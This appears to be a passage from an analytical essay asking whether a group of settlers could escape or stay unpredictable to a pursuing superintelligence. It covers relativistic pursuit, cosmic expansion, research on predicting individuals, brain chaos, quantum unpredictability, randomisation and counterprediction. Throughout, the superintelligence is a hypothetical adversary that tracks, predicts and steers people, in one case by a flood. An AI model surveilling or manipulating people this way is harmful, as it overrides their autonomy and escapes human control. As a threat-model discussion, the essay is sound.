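At 0.98*c* the settlers' great-grandchildren could live and die without being caught, but only if they stayed on the ship. Settlers who travelled at 0.5*c* and stopped at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, would arrive after about eight and a half years. The pursuer would arrive nearly six years later.

Nothing that people can build comes close to these speeds. The space probe Voyager 1 travels at about 17 km per second, and a pursuer at 0.99*c* would cover the distance it travels in ten years in five hours. Such speeds are out of reach partly because they take so much energy. Every kilogram moving at 0.5*c* carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, so a ship of 1,000 tonnes would need about 23 times the energy the world uses in a year, even if none were wasted.

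The pursuer could be much lighter because it would carry no one. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg considered small self-copying probes travelling between galaxies at 50, 80 and 99 per cent of the speed of light. Machines at home would launch the probes, which would carry fuel only to slow down on arrival. The three speeds corresponded to fission, fusion and antimatter rockets. A probe meant to ram a ship would not have to slow down. At 0.99*c*, one weighing a kilogram would need about 25,000 times less energy than the settlers' ship. Its collision with the ship would release as much energy as 67 million tonnes of TNT, more than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

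A pursuer sent after the ship might well miss it. If the ship changed its sideways velocity by 10 km per second after the pursuer's builders last saw it, ten years later it would be more than 3 billion km from where they expected. The pursuer would therefore need sensors, and fuel to change course, which would make it heavier. Sending thousands of pursuers would also improve the chance of a hit. Interstellar space is probably a better hiding place than a mountain valley, at least once the engine is off, but an engine powerful enough to reach 0.5*c* would have been bright enough to show everyone which way the ship was going.

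### Escape by the expansion of the universe

If space were not expanding, a faster pursuer that kept track of its target would always catch it eventually. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. A fugitive might hope to get into a region that the pursuer could never reach.

How far light can still travel depends on the present rate of expansion, *H*₀, and on the shares of the universe's energy that are matter, Ωₘ, and dark energy, Ω_Λ. Measured by where galaxies are today, the limit is

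*D* = (*c*/*H*₀) ∫₀¹ d*x* / √(Ωₘ*x*³ + Ω_Λ),

where *x* is the present scale of the universe divided by its scale at a later time. The Planck satellite's measurements give *H*₀ = 67.4 km per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years), Ωₘ = 0.315 and Ω_Λ = 0.685. With those values, *D* is about 16.7 billion light years. Some measurements of nearer galaxies suggest a rate of about 73, which would bring *D* down to roughly 15.3 billion.

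Fugitives may still be within a pursuer's reach even when the space between them is growing faster than light. Galaxies more than about 14.5 billion light years away are receding faster than light, yet a signal sent now can reach those closer than 16.7 billion light years. The signal enters regions that are receding from Earth almost as fast as it is moving, and it gradually gets through them.

The correct test compares all the ground that each craft can ever cover. If the fugitives keep a constant speed *v* relative to the galaxies around them, given as a fraction of the speed of light, they can cover *vD*. A pursuer with speed *w* that starts *T* years later has lost *T* light years of the available distance, so it can cover *w*(*D* − *T*). The fugitives stay ahead for ever only if *vD* is greater than *w*(*D* − *T*), which means

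*v*/*w* > 1 − *T*/*D*,

with *T* in years and *D* in light years. For a ten-year start, *T*/*D* is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The fugitives must therefore match the pursuer's speed to within 6 parts in 10 billion. If the pursuer travels at 0.99*c*, they can afford to be slower by about 18 centimetres per second. The reason is that a gap of ten light years is tiny by cosmic standards, and expansion widens it by only about 20 centimetres per second.

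At 0.5*c*, the escapees would need a head start of more than 8 billion years. Even these figures understate the head start needed. Gravity prevents expansion inside our own group of galaxies, so expansion would not help the escapees for the first few million light years. The figures also assume constant speed, which requires an engine that never stops. Coasting craft gradually slow down relative to the galaxies they pass, and the slower of two coasting craft loses a larger share of its speed.

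Suppose the settlers exactly matched the pursuer's speed of 0.99*c* and kept their ten-year lead. They would be safe while they kept moving. To settle safely, they would have to reach a place that the pursuer never could. All such places within their range lie in a shell less than ten light years thick, now about 16.5 billion light years away. Getting there would take about 370 billion years, some 27 times the present age of the universe.

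## How well individuals can be predicted so far

A superintelligence that knows where the settlers are would still need a target model to predict what they will do next. A target model estimates the probability of each thing a person or group might do, based on a description of the situation they are about to face and records such as their past choices, messages and medical history. For example, it might give one settler a 70 per cent chance of walking to town before the first snow.

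Researchers have tested models of people on four tasks: predicting how a crowd will divide, how one person will answer a question, what one person will choose next, and how a person's life will turn out years later. A model's good score on one task is only weak evidence that it will do well on the others.

### Crowds

Crowds are the easiest to predict because individual surprises partly cancel out. Suppose each of the 150 settlers has an independent 30 per cent chance of falling ill in winter. Nobody can say who will fall ill, but about 95 per cent of the time the number will be between 34 and 56. These surprises cancel out less if the settlers infect one another or all listen to the same persuasive neighbour.

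Language models are already fairly good at predicting how groups of people will answer questions, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that they imitate the average of a group far better than they imitate any individual in it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, able to run on a laptop, that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 76.8 per cent for a statistical model. On questions left out of its training, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would have missed by 5.6 per cent, so much of the system's accuracy comes from knowing what people in general think. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulations predicted the results of survey experiments about as well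 as human forecasters.

### One person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each. The participants also twice answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with two weeks in between. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview, their other survey answers or both, and asked it to reply as that person would. They have since repeated the simulations with newer models, and the first two columns of figures below come from those results. The last column shows how much of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency each method closes.

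| Method | Answers correct | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress beyond the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35% | 44% | – |
| Give everyone the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

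People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. Researchers often divide a model's score by this consistency score, because it seems unfair to expect the model to do better. The 2024 version of the project became known for scoring 85 per cent on that scale. Giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 75 per cent on the same scale, so the 85 per cent result does not mean that the model captured 85 per cent of each person.

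A model can also predict people more accurately than they agree with themselves, so their consistency is not a true upper limit. Suppose somebody answers yes to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Any two of their answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a normalised score of 110 per cent (0.90 ÷ 0.82).

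In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on the twins and on 1,784 of the people. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for one given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were a little better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between their answers and the real ones was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

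Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how such twins can look accurate. They used survey data on 2,058 people, who had answered many of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. From each answer they subtracted the average answer to that question, leaving only how the person differed from the average. About 61 per cent of this variation was stable, and 39 per cent changed between the two sittings. The twins accounted for about 5 per cent of this variation. Yet they scored 89.0 per cent on the usual normalised scale, where predicting the average answer for everybody scored 92.6 per cent.

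A model could explain at most the stable 61 per cent from records that contain nothing about the day of the second sitting. Some of the other 39 per cent may come from tiredness or a bad mood, which a superintelligence could detect by watching the person that morning, but not from an archive of old messages.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In a comparison by Ahn and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation between people than the older GPT-4.1. A simple regression given the same records, plus other participants' answers to the question, explained 15 per cent of the variation, while the twins explained 5 per cent. The records therefore contained more information about each person than the twins' answers reflected.

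Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. The twins in Ahn and colleagues' study captured far more of people's individual views on public policy than of their other answers. Park and colleagues, whose survey is largely about attitudes, found that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to another four in ten. When the same participants played economic games for real money, the interviews and surveys did not help predict their choices. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. This evidence suggests that the settlers' old messages would reveal a good deal about their politics but much less about how each of them would share out the food after a failed harvest.

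### The next choice

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of predicting people's choices, using a language model called Centaur. The data came from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In many of these experiments, people repeatedly choose between options and learn which pays best. The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each prediction, they gave it the person's earlier choices in the session.

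Centaur's score was its average log-loss, where log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. The average was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−0.44), or about 64 per cent. The same language model without the extra training gave 56 per cent, and specialised psychological models gave 57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. That is a real advance in psychology, but still leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single choice in a simple laboratory task.

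Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models on the same data and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. The models' scores lay close together, "as though against a ceiling", and each doubling of the training data helped less than the last. The ceiling might come from randomness in people's choices or from a limit of the training method, and Oh and Gobet could not separate the two. On 18 new experiments, which are closer to what life in the valley would be like, the larger models were clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling.

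Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour, not of cognition. For forecasting, that matters only if it makes the model fail in unfamiliar situations. Such models do use the details of the task, though some critics suspected that they mostly continue the pattern of earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what participants saw and what feedback they received with generic text, the models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training.

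Language models can be worse than simpler tools at predicting the choices people make outside the laboratory. In *Complexity Science · Interactive benchmark*, 1,511 people in Serbia each reacted to 56 real posts. A simple text classifier predicted whether a given person would like a new post better than every language-model agent tested.

### Paths and endings

Small error rates in predicting single choices compound over a long sequence. If each of 100 independent predictions has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. But for 150 settlers making 100 choices each, even 99.9 per cent accuracy leaves only about one chance in 3.3 million of predicting every choice. Centaur's average log-loss implies that it would typically assign a probability of about one in 10¹⁹ to the exact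 sequence of 100 choices a person made.

Real errors are not independent. A model that accurately represents somebody's habits may predict them correctly day after day, and if the errors in the first example always occurred together, the chance of a perfect forecast would be 95 per cent. One error can also cause others. If the model wrongly predicts that a settler will marry, many of its later forecasts will be wrong because they assume the marriage.

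An observer who cares only about the final outcome can ignore most of this, because many paths may lead to the same outcome. Suppose the 150 settlers vote on whether to leave the valley, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to go. If the observer predicts "go" for everyone, the chance of getting every vote right is about 5 in 10³⁴, but the chance that a majority votes to leave is about 99 per cent. An observer who could also intervene along the way would need even less foresight.

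When an outcome depends on one uncertain event, it is no easier to predict than the path to it. If a vote were tied and the chair had to break the tie, a forecast of the result would be only as accurate as the model of the chair.

### The course of a life

Most life outcomes have proved hard to predict. The first large public test was the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the other half. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the household was evicted,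 whether the main carer was laid off, and whether the main carer took job training.

The organisers measured accuracy by

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average).

On the *R*² scale, perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. At an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than from predicting the average. A model with just four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

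The scores for the yes-or-no outcomes make the predictions look worse than they are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that *R*² is hard to compare across events with different frequencies, and only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose half of all families had a 3 per cent risk of eviction and half a 9 per cent risk. A model that gave every family's risk exactly would have an *R*² of only about 0.016, even though it had identified a threefold difference in risk.

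The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen method did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Scores that combined several survey answers had a median *R*² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for single answers, as one would expect if chance details partly cancel out.

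*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with much richer data, in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They used either a detailed survey of about 1,400 people whose outcomes were known, or government registers covering all six million people in the age group. The best survey model identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct. The best register model identified 64 per cent, but only 55 per cent of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct.

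The contest combined these two rates into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The survey model scored 0.76 and the register model 0.59. The survey sample contained a larger share of parents, which makes a high score easier to get, but the register model still did not score higher when the researchers tested both on the same people. A model that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64, so those plans were more useful for prediction than decades of data on family ties, work, income and housing.

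### Missing information or real chance?

These poor results could mean that the researchers lacked the right data and methods, which a superintelligence might have. They could also mean that the lives themselves were unpredictable. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error in a way that helps to separate the two:

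expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + squared error in estimating the average for such people.

Better methods and more cases reduce the second part. Only different or more detailed records reduce the first part. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible because it is fixed once researchers have chosen their data, but a superintelligence could choose other data.

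The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the records had missed. One girl, Hennessey, had chosen the lowest option when asked how close she felt to her mother, but the survey had no way to record that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. A close enough observer could have known both facts by the time the children were nine. Bella's father died unexpectedly, and Charles spent one term doing online school in the basement and playing video games, but these things happened later, so nobody could have recorded them at that age.

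Other work also suggests that better records would improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. In the Dutch contest, adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. The registers available to the teams had no records of medical treatments or prescriptions, which a superintelligence might obtain.

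The evidence that better methods would help is more mixed. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model, trained on about 65,000 people's lives, that beat traditional models across 18 types of tasks. But in the Dutch contest, two language-style models designed for life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the older method that won. Training on more people would not have helped much either, since the register model gained little after the first 100,000. In the American contest, the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The teams may have extracted nearly everything from the data, or they may all have overlooked the same patterns. A superintelligence might find those patterns, so the teams' agreement is weaker evidence of a limit on prediction than it looks.

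Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate the limit directly. They simulated a population in which a model had data on everyone's age, partnership and intentions, and nobody changed their mind. Chance determined only how long conception took, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. Even then, the best possible F1 score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The actual winner scored 0.76, which suggests that both missing information and chance mattered. Some of what they counted as chance might be predictable with better knowledge of biology, but they also left out changes of mind, separations and other events that would make births harder to predict.

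A superintelligence could probably predict people much better than the entrants in these contests did if it could keep observing them and asking them questions. Settlers who had broken contact would be harder to predict. It could study their old records more thoroughly than the entrants could, but it would also have to forecast the deaths, quarrels and friendships that followed the move, which those records would not include.

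## Limits on prediction: chaos, chance and defiance

Better records would help a superintelligence predict the settlers, but some of their choices might stay unpredictable however good the records were. Chaos in their brains might magnify differences too small for anyone to measure. The settlers might decide by tossing a coin. They might also find out what the superintelligence expects them to do, and do something else.

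### How far ahead a forecast can reach

When a system is chaotic, a small error in measuring its present state grows exponentially, multiplying by *e*^(λ*t*) in a time *t*. Mathematicians call the growth rate λ the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after

*t* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose the error doubles every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error can predict about ten days ahead. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add about ten more days, and so would the next thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. A superintelligence could design better instruments than ours, but the error would still double every day.

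Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a smaller example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the width of a disk. An initial error a thousand times smaller than an atom would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

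A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that the unpredictability of a table with no player doesn't show how well somebody could play. Another, on Heninger and Johnson's post, points out that expert players keep the ball where they can act on it and avoid the more chaotic regions. A superintelligence planning to influence the settlers would presumably do the same, and choose plans that work however the unpredictable parts turn out.

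### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson's work was part of a wider investigation by the research group AI Impacts, which also studied whether people are chaotic. The group's *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects experiments on nervous systems of increasing size. One neuron in the spiny lobster operates near the boundary between regular and chaotic firing. In guinea pigs, a network of connected neurons was clearly chaotic, with errors doubling about every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

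Some nerve cells switch between regular and chaotic activity. When researchers showed slow flashes of light to the retinas of salamander larvae and people, each flash produced the same response. Above nine flashes a second, only every other response was the same, and above 12 the pattern repeated every four flashes. Above 15 the response was chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells an odor it has learned. A more recent study, *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons*, found signs of chaos among more than 1,800 neurons recorded inside people's brains during a memory task.

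The evidence about whole brains is much less clear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some researchers find signs of chaos in normal recordings, while others show that certain kinds of noise would look the same. Recordings made during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and their errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The formula shows how little better measurement would help at these speeds:

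| System | How fast errors grow | Extra forecast from measuring 1,000 times better | Extra forecast from measuring a trillion times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Double every day | 10 days | 40 days |
| Pinball | Fivefold each bounce | 4 bounces | 17 bounces |
| Brain during a seizure | Double every 0.3–0.5 seconds | 3–5 seconds | 12–20 seconds |
| Guinea pig neurons | Double every 5–10 milliseconds | 0.05–0.1 seconds | 0.2–0.4 seconds |

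If errors doubled every 0.4 seconds, seeing one minute further ahead would require measurements about 10⁴⁵ times better.

These figures are about electrical signals, and forecasting what a settler will do doesn't require predicting most of those signals. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. But two copies of a hungry settler could have different neurons firing a minute from now and still both be eating breakfast. A settler's choices can be predictable much further ahead than the firing of their neurons, but nobody has measured how far.

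The largest open question is whether uncertainty passes all the way from atoms to behaviour. Quantum effects make some uncertainty about atoms unavoidable. If proteins, neurons and networks of neurons each amplify it, it could change what a person does, and no outside observer could prevent this by measuring more carefully. This would not happen if one of those levels averaged out the disturbances below it, as the pressure in a tyre averages over the motion of countless molecules. The important uncertainty would then come from the person's surroundings, which a superintelligence might be able to measure or control. AI Impacts finds examples of both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at nearly every scale, and thinks uncertainty probably does pass through every level in some part of the brain, some of the time.

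In *A week in the life of the human brain*, Wang describes 3 to 12 days of continuous recordings from electrodes inside the heads of 20 people going about ordinary activities. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, and changes of behaviour came with bursts of chaotic activity. If this pattern is general, a superintelligence might easily predict that a settler mending a fence will carry on, but find it much harder to predict what the settler will do next.

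### What chaos leaves open to a superintelligence

Even when nobody can predict exactly what a chaotic system will do, its statistics may be predictable. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on the settlers on a given day next year, but can say how many wet days they should expect. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but warn that in more complicated ones the statistics themselves can change unpredictably. If a settler's temper is like the weather in a stable climate, the superintelligence could predict roughly how many quarrels there would be but not when they would happen. If it is like the weather in a climate that is itself shifting chaotically, even the number of quarrels would be hard to forecast.

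The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to rule out planning by people as well as by a superintelligence, yet people plan quite successfully. It argues that a superintelligence could do little better only if humans had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and that there is no good reason to believe they have. The last section's results don't suggest it either, since a simple regression found about three times as much in people's records as a language model did.

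The sensitivity that ruins forecasts can also help anyone trying to control a chaotic system. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post calls such systems "steerable", because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. But the formula implies that the effect of a push grows at the same rate as the error in the forecast, so if they start out equal, they will still be equal ten days later. The push therefore determines the outcome only if it is larger than the error in the controller's knowledge. A butterfly could be enough to steer a storm if the controller knew the state of the air down to the last butterfly, but a controller whose errors were as large as a rain cloud would need pushes of that size.

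A controller who keeps measuring needs much less knowledge, because it only has to cancel the errors that have grown since its last correction. AI Impacts uses the example of cloud seeding, which gives people partial control over the weather if they adjust it daily. Complete control over a chaotic brain would take corrections more than once a second, some of them made with microscopic precision inside the head. A superintelligence would need far less control than that if it only wanted the settlers to plant barley.

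The superintelligence could also remove the chaos instead of tracking it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that vibrating it fast enough forces it to stand upright, which makes it very easy to predict. A flood would similarly make the settlers easier to predict, because nearly all of them would climb the same hill whatever their neurons were doing beforehand.

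### Aaronson's case for deeper unpredictability

Chaos and quantum randomness might still leave a superintelligence with accurate odds. It might not know whether a settler will leave in the spring, but it could know that the chance is 23 per cent. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) explores whether people could be unpredictable in a stronger sense, in which even the odds are unknowable. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Whether we will meet extraterrestrials within 500 years is uncertain in this way because there is no agreed way to work out the odds, whereas almost everyone would agree on the odds that the last digit of a share index will be even in three weeks' time.

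Aaronson looks for a physical source of such uncertainty in the no-cloning theorem, which states that no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. A simple quantum state has two components, with sizes α and β. Two copies would have components of sizes α², αβ, αβ and β², which no process can produce from the original because quantum mechanics allows only changes that are linear in α and β. A scanner therefore can't copy an unknown state exactly, and measuring the state reveals only part of its information and destroys the rest.

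This alone would not make the odds unknowable, because anyone who knows how a quantum state came about can calculate the probability of every result. Aaronson therefore supposes that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", have survived from the early universe and that nobody can learn what they were. If a brain amplified a freebit enough to make a critical neuron fire, no observer could give reliable odds for what the person did next.

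He argues only that this is consistent with known physics and that neuroscience could refute it, and says he remains sceptical of it himself. Whether it is true depends mainly on the scale at which thinking happens. If everything that matters to a decision is recorded in features much larger than the quantum scale, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, tiny machines could in principle read it all without disturbing it, and freebits would add only a little noise. If there is no such gap between the scale of thinking and the quantum scale, a perfect target model of a living person is physically impossible.

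Aaronson thinks the weather probably does not have Knightian uncertainty. Adding one butterfly to the atmosphere might change whether a storm hits Shanghai next year, but it would hardly change the probability of a storm, which already averages over millions of other butterflies. He thinks one neuron in a brain could plausibly change the probability of a decision, and that decision might affect the rest of the person's life.

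Aaronson argues that people are predictable enough for advertisers, salespeople and demagogues to exploit them, but far less predictable than a comet. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts what most people will order for dinner and which socks they will put on, but regularly fails to predict their most important decisions. He suspects most people would still feel basically free. He adds that investors, pundits and intelligence analysts keep failing to foresee what individuals and whole populations will do.

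The record of human pundits is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could predict, since it might see what they missed. The distinction between predicting someone's dinner and predicting their important decisions is more useful. If Aaronson's machine fairly represents what is possible, a superintelligence could know when each settler would go to town and what they would buy there, yet fail to foresee who would decide to leave the valley for good. It could still use much of what it knew, just as a trader can use the knowledge that the settlers will need salt in October without knowing anything about their freebits.

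### A private coin

People who want to be unpredictable can do without any special physics in their heads, because they can let something else decide. The standard illustration is matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. Suppose the superintelligence wins if the choices match and a settler wins if they differ. If the settler chooses heads with probability *p* and the superintelligence guesses heads with probability *q*, the probability of a match is

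*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When *p* is one half, this equals one half whatever *q* is. The superintelligence could know everything about the settler's past and still win only half the time, provided it knows nothing about how the coin will land. The philosopher Michael Scriven made the general point in 1965 that someone who chooses at random among *n* options limits any predictor to a success rate of 1/*n*. The chance of guessing ten fair tosses in a row is one in 1,024.

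The coin has to be private as well as fair. A superintelligence with a fast enough camera could measure a spinning coin and work out how it will land. Ordinary computer programs usually produce "random" numbers from a formula, and anyone who knows the formula and the starting value can produce the same ones. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, suggests a device based on quantum events, which on the usual view of quantum theory nobody can predict. The settlers could use a Geiger counter and take the north path if it clicks an even number of times in the next minute. With an average of 20 clicks a minute, the chance of an even number should in theory differ from one half by only about two parts in a billion billion.

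If the settlers choose by tossing a coin, the superintelligence can't tell which option they will take, but it can still see what the options are. If there are only two paths to town, it can put the same leaflet on both. It can also work out how much the settlers care about each option, which affects how they should randomise. Suppose it can post somebody on only one of the paths. Reaching town without meeting that person is worth 10 points to the settlers by the easy path and 4 by the hard one, and meeting the person is worth 0.

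If the settlers choose a path by tossing a fair coin, the superintelligence should watch the easy path, which leaves them with an average of 2 points. If they instead take the easy path with probability 2/7, they average 20/7, or about 2.9 points, whichever path it watches. A superintelligence that knows the stakes can calculate that probability too, but it still won't know which path they will take on a given day.

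Random decisions are also often worse ones. The settlers would be foolish to toss a coin to decide whether to treat a sick child, and the superintelligence could predict that they won't. It might also predict when they will ignore a toss. Suppose a settler tosses a coin to decide between an easy path and a hard one, but ignores half of the tosses that favour the hard path. The settler then takes the easy path 75 per cent of the time, so the superintelligence can be right that often by always guessing "easy".

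The settlement as a whole would still be predictable if the settlers made decisions by tossing coins. If all 150 tossed fair coins to decide whether to spend the winter in town, between 63 and 87 of them would go about 95 per cent of the time. The superintelligence could order roughly the right amount of food for the town without knowing which settlers were coming.

### Choosing at random without a coin

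People are bad at making random choices. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked users to press the G and H keys in any order they liked, and it tried to guess each press. It only looked at which key had usually followed the same recent sequence, and it regularly reached about 70 per cent accuracy. At that rate, the chance of guessing ten presses in a row is about 3 per cent, nearly 30 times the chance with a fair coin. This suggests that most people, unaided, don't manage to be as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, although Scriven thought it fairly easy to invent a mental procedure that was. A superintelligence would also look for far subtler patterns than Aaronson's program did.

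Aaronson compares this with an experiment that used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press. The predictions came four or more seconds in advance but were right only about 60 per cent of the time. A list of someone's previous key presses may predict this kind of choice better than a brain scan does, though the two tests differed.

Erratic behaviour is an old defence against predators. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* describes how a moth that hears a bat first turns away from the sound. As the bat comes closer, the neurons that control the moth's flight fire more and more erratically, until the moth tumbles through the air. The moth needs to be unpredictable for only a few seconds, but the settlers would have to be unpredictable for years while also sowing and harvesting at the right times, which are easy to predict.

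### Doing the opposite

A settler who knows what the superintelligence has predicted can do something else. Scriven tried to turn this into a proof that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. He imagined a person who most wants to prove the predictor wrong, has the same information as the predictor, and has enough computing power to repeat its calculation. If the information implied that this person would go north, the person would work that out and go south. The prediction would then be false, so the information can't have implied a correct prediction.

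Scriven thought this went further than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can spoil it. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping its forecast secret, but on Scriven's argument it would have no correct forecast to keep secret. As he put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Defiance of this kind would also defeat prediction more reliably than tossing a coin. With two options, the predictor would be wrong about a coin toss half the time, but it would be wrong every time about someone who repeated its calculation and did the opposite.

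A year later, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in the proof. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, they explain that the proof assumes the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one does, the more the other has to do, and there may be no amount of computing power that lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the person never learns what to defy and the prediction succeeds. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess.

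That objection is a serious problem for the settlers. A superintelligence would have far more computing power than they do, so it would probably finish its calculations and they would not. They would also lack its information. Scriven concedes that a defiant person is predictable if they are wrong about what the predictor knows. A settler might think, "It expects me to go north, because I always do, so I'll go south." If the superintelligence has read the diary in which the settler described this trick, it will expect them to go south.

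The argument is much stronger when the superintelligence has to announce its forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when somebody enters the prediction "green" and a green light when somebody enters "red". More knowledge or speed would not make the prediction correct, because the box acts only after receiving it. The box is extremely simple, so defeating the prediction requires neither intelligence nor free will.

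Ismael finds this puzzling, since in a deterministic universe the past fixes what the box will do, and a being that knew enough should be able to announce it. She concludes that no being inside the universe could know enough. To be certain what a settler will do one minute from now, the being would have to know about everything within 18 million km that might affect the settler, because light can cover that distance in a minute, but light from the edge of that region has not reached the being yet. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the puzzle needs no such solution. They compare it to saying that you correctly predict a person will have eggs for breakfast and that the person won't have them because they heard you, which is incoherent however much you know.

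The settlers' position is the same whoever is right. Very little that happens millions of kilometres away affects what they do in the next minute, so a superintelligence could usually predict their actions without the knowledge that Ismael rules out. It also doesn't have to announce its forecasts. Aaronson points out that a predictor could seal its forecast in an envelope for the person to open afterwards. The person would have no chance to defy the forecast, so it would be just as accurate as one that nobody ever saw.

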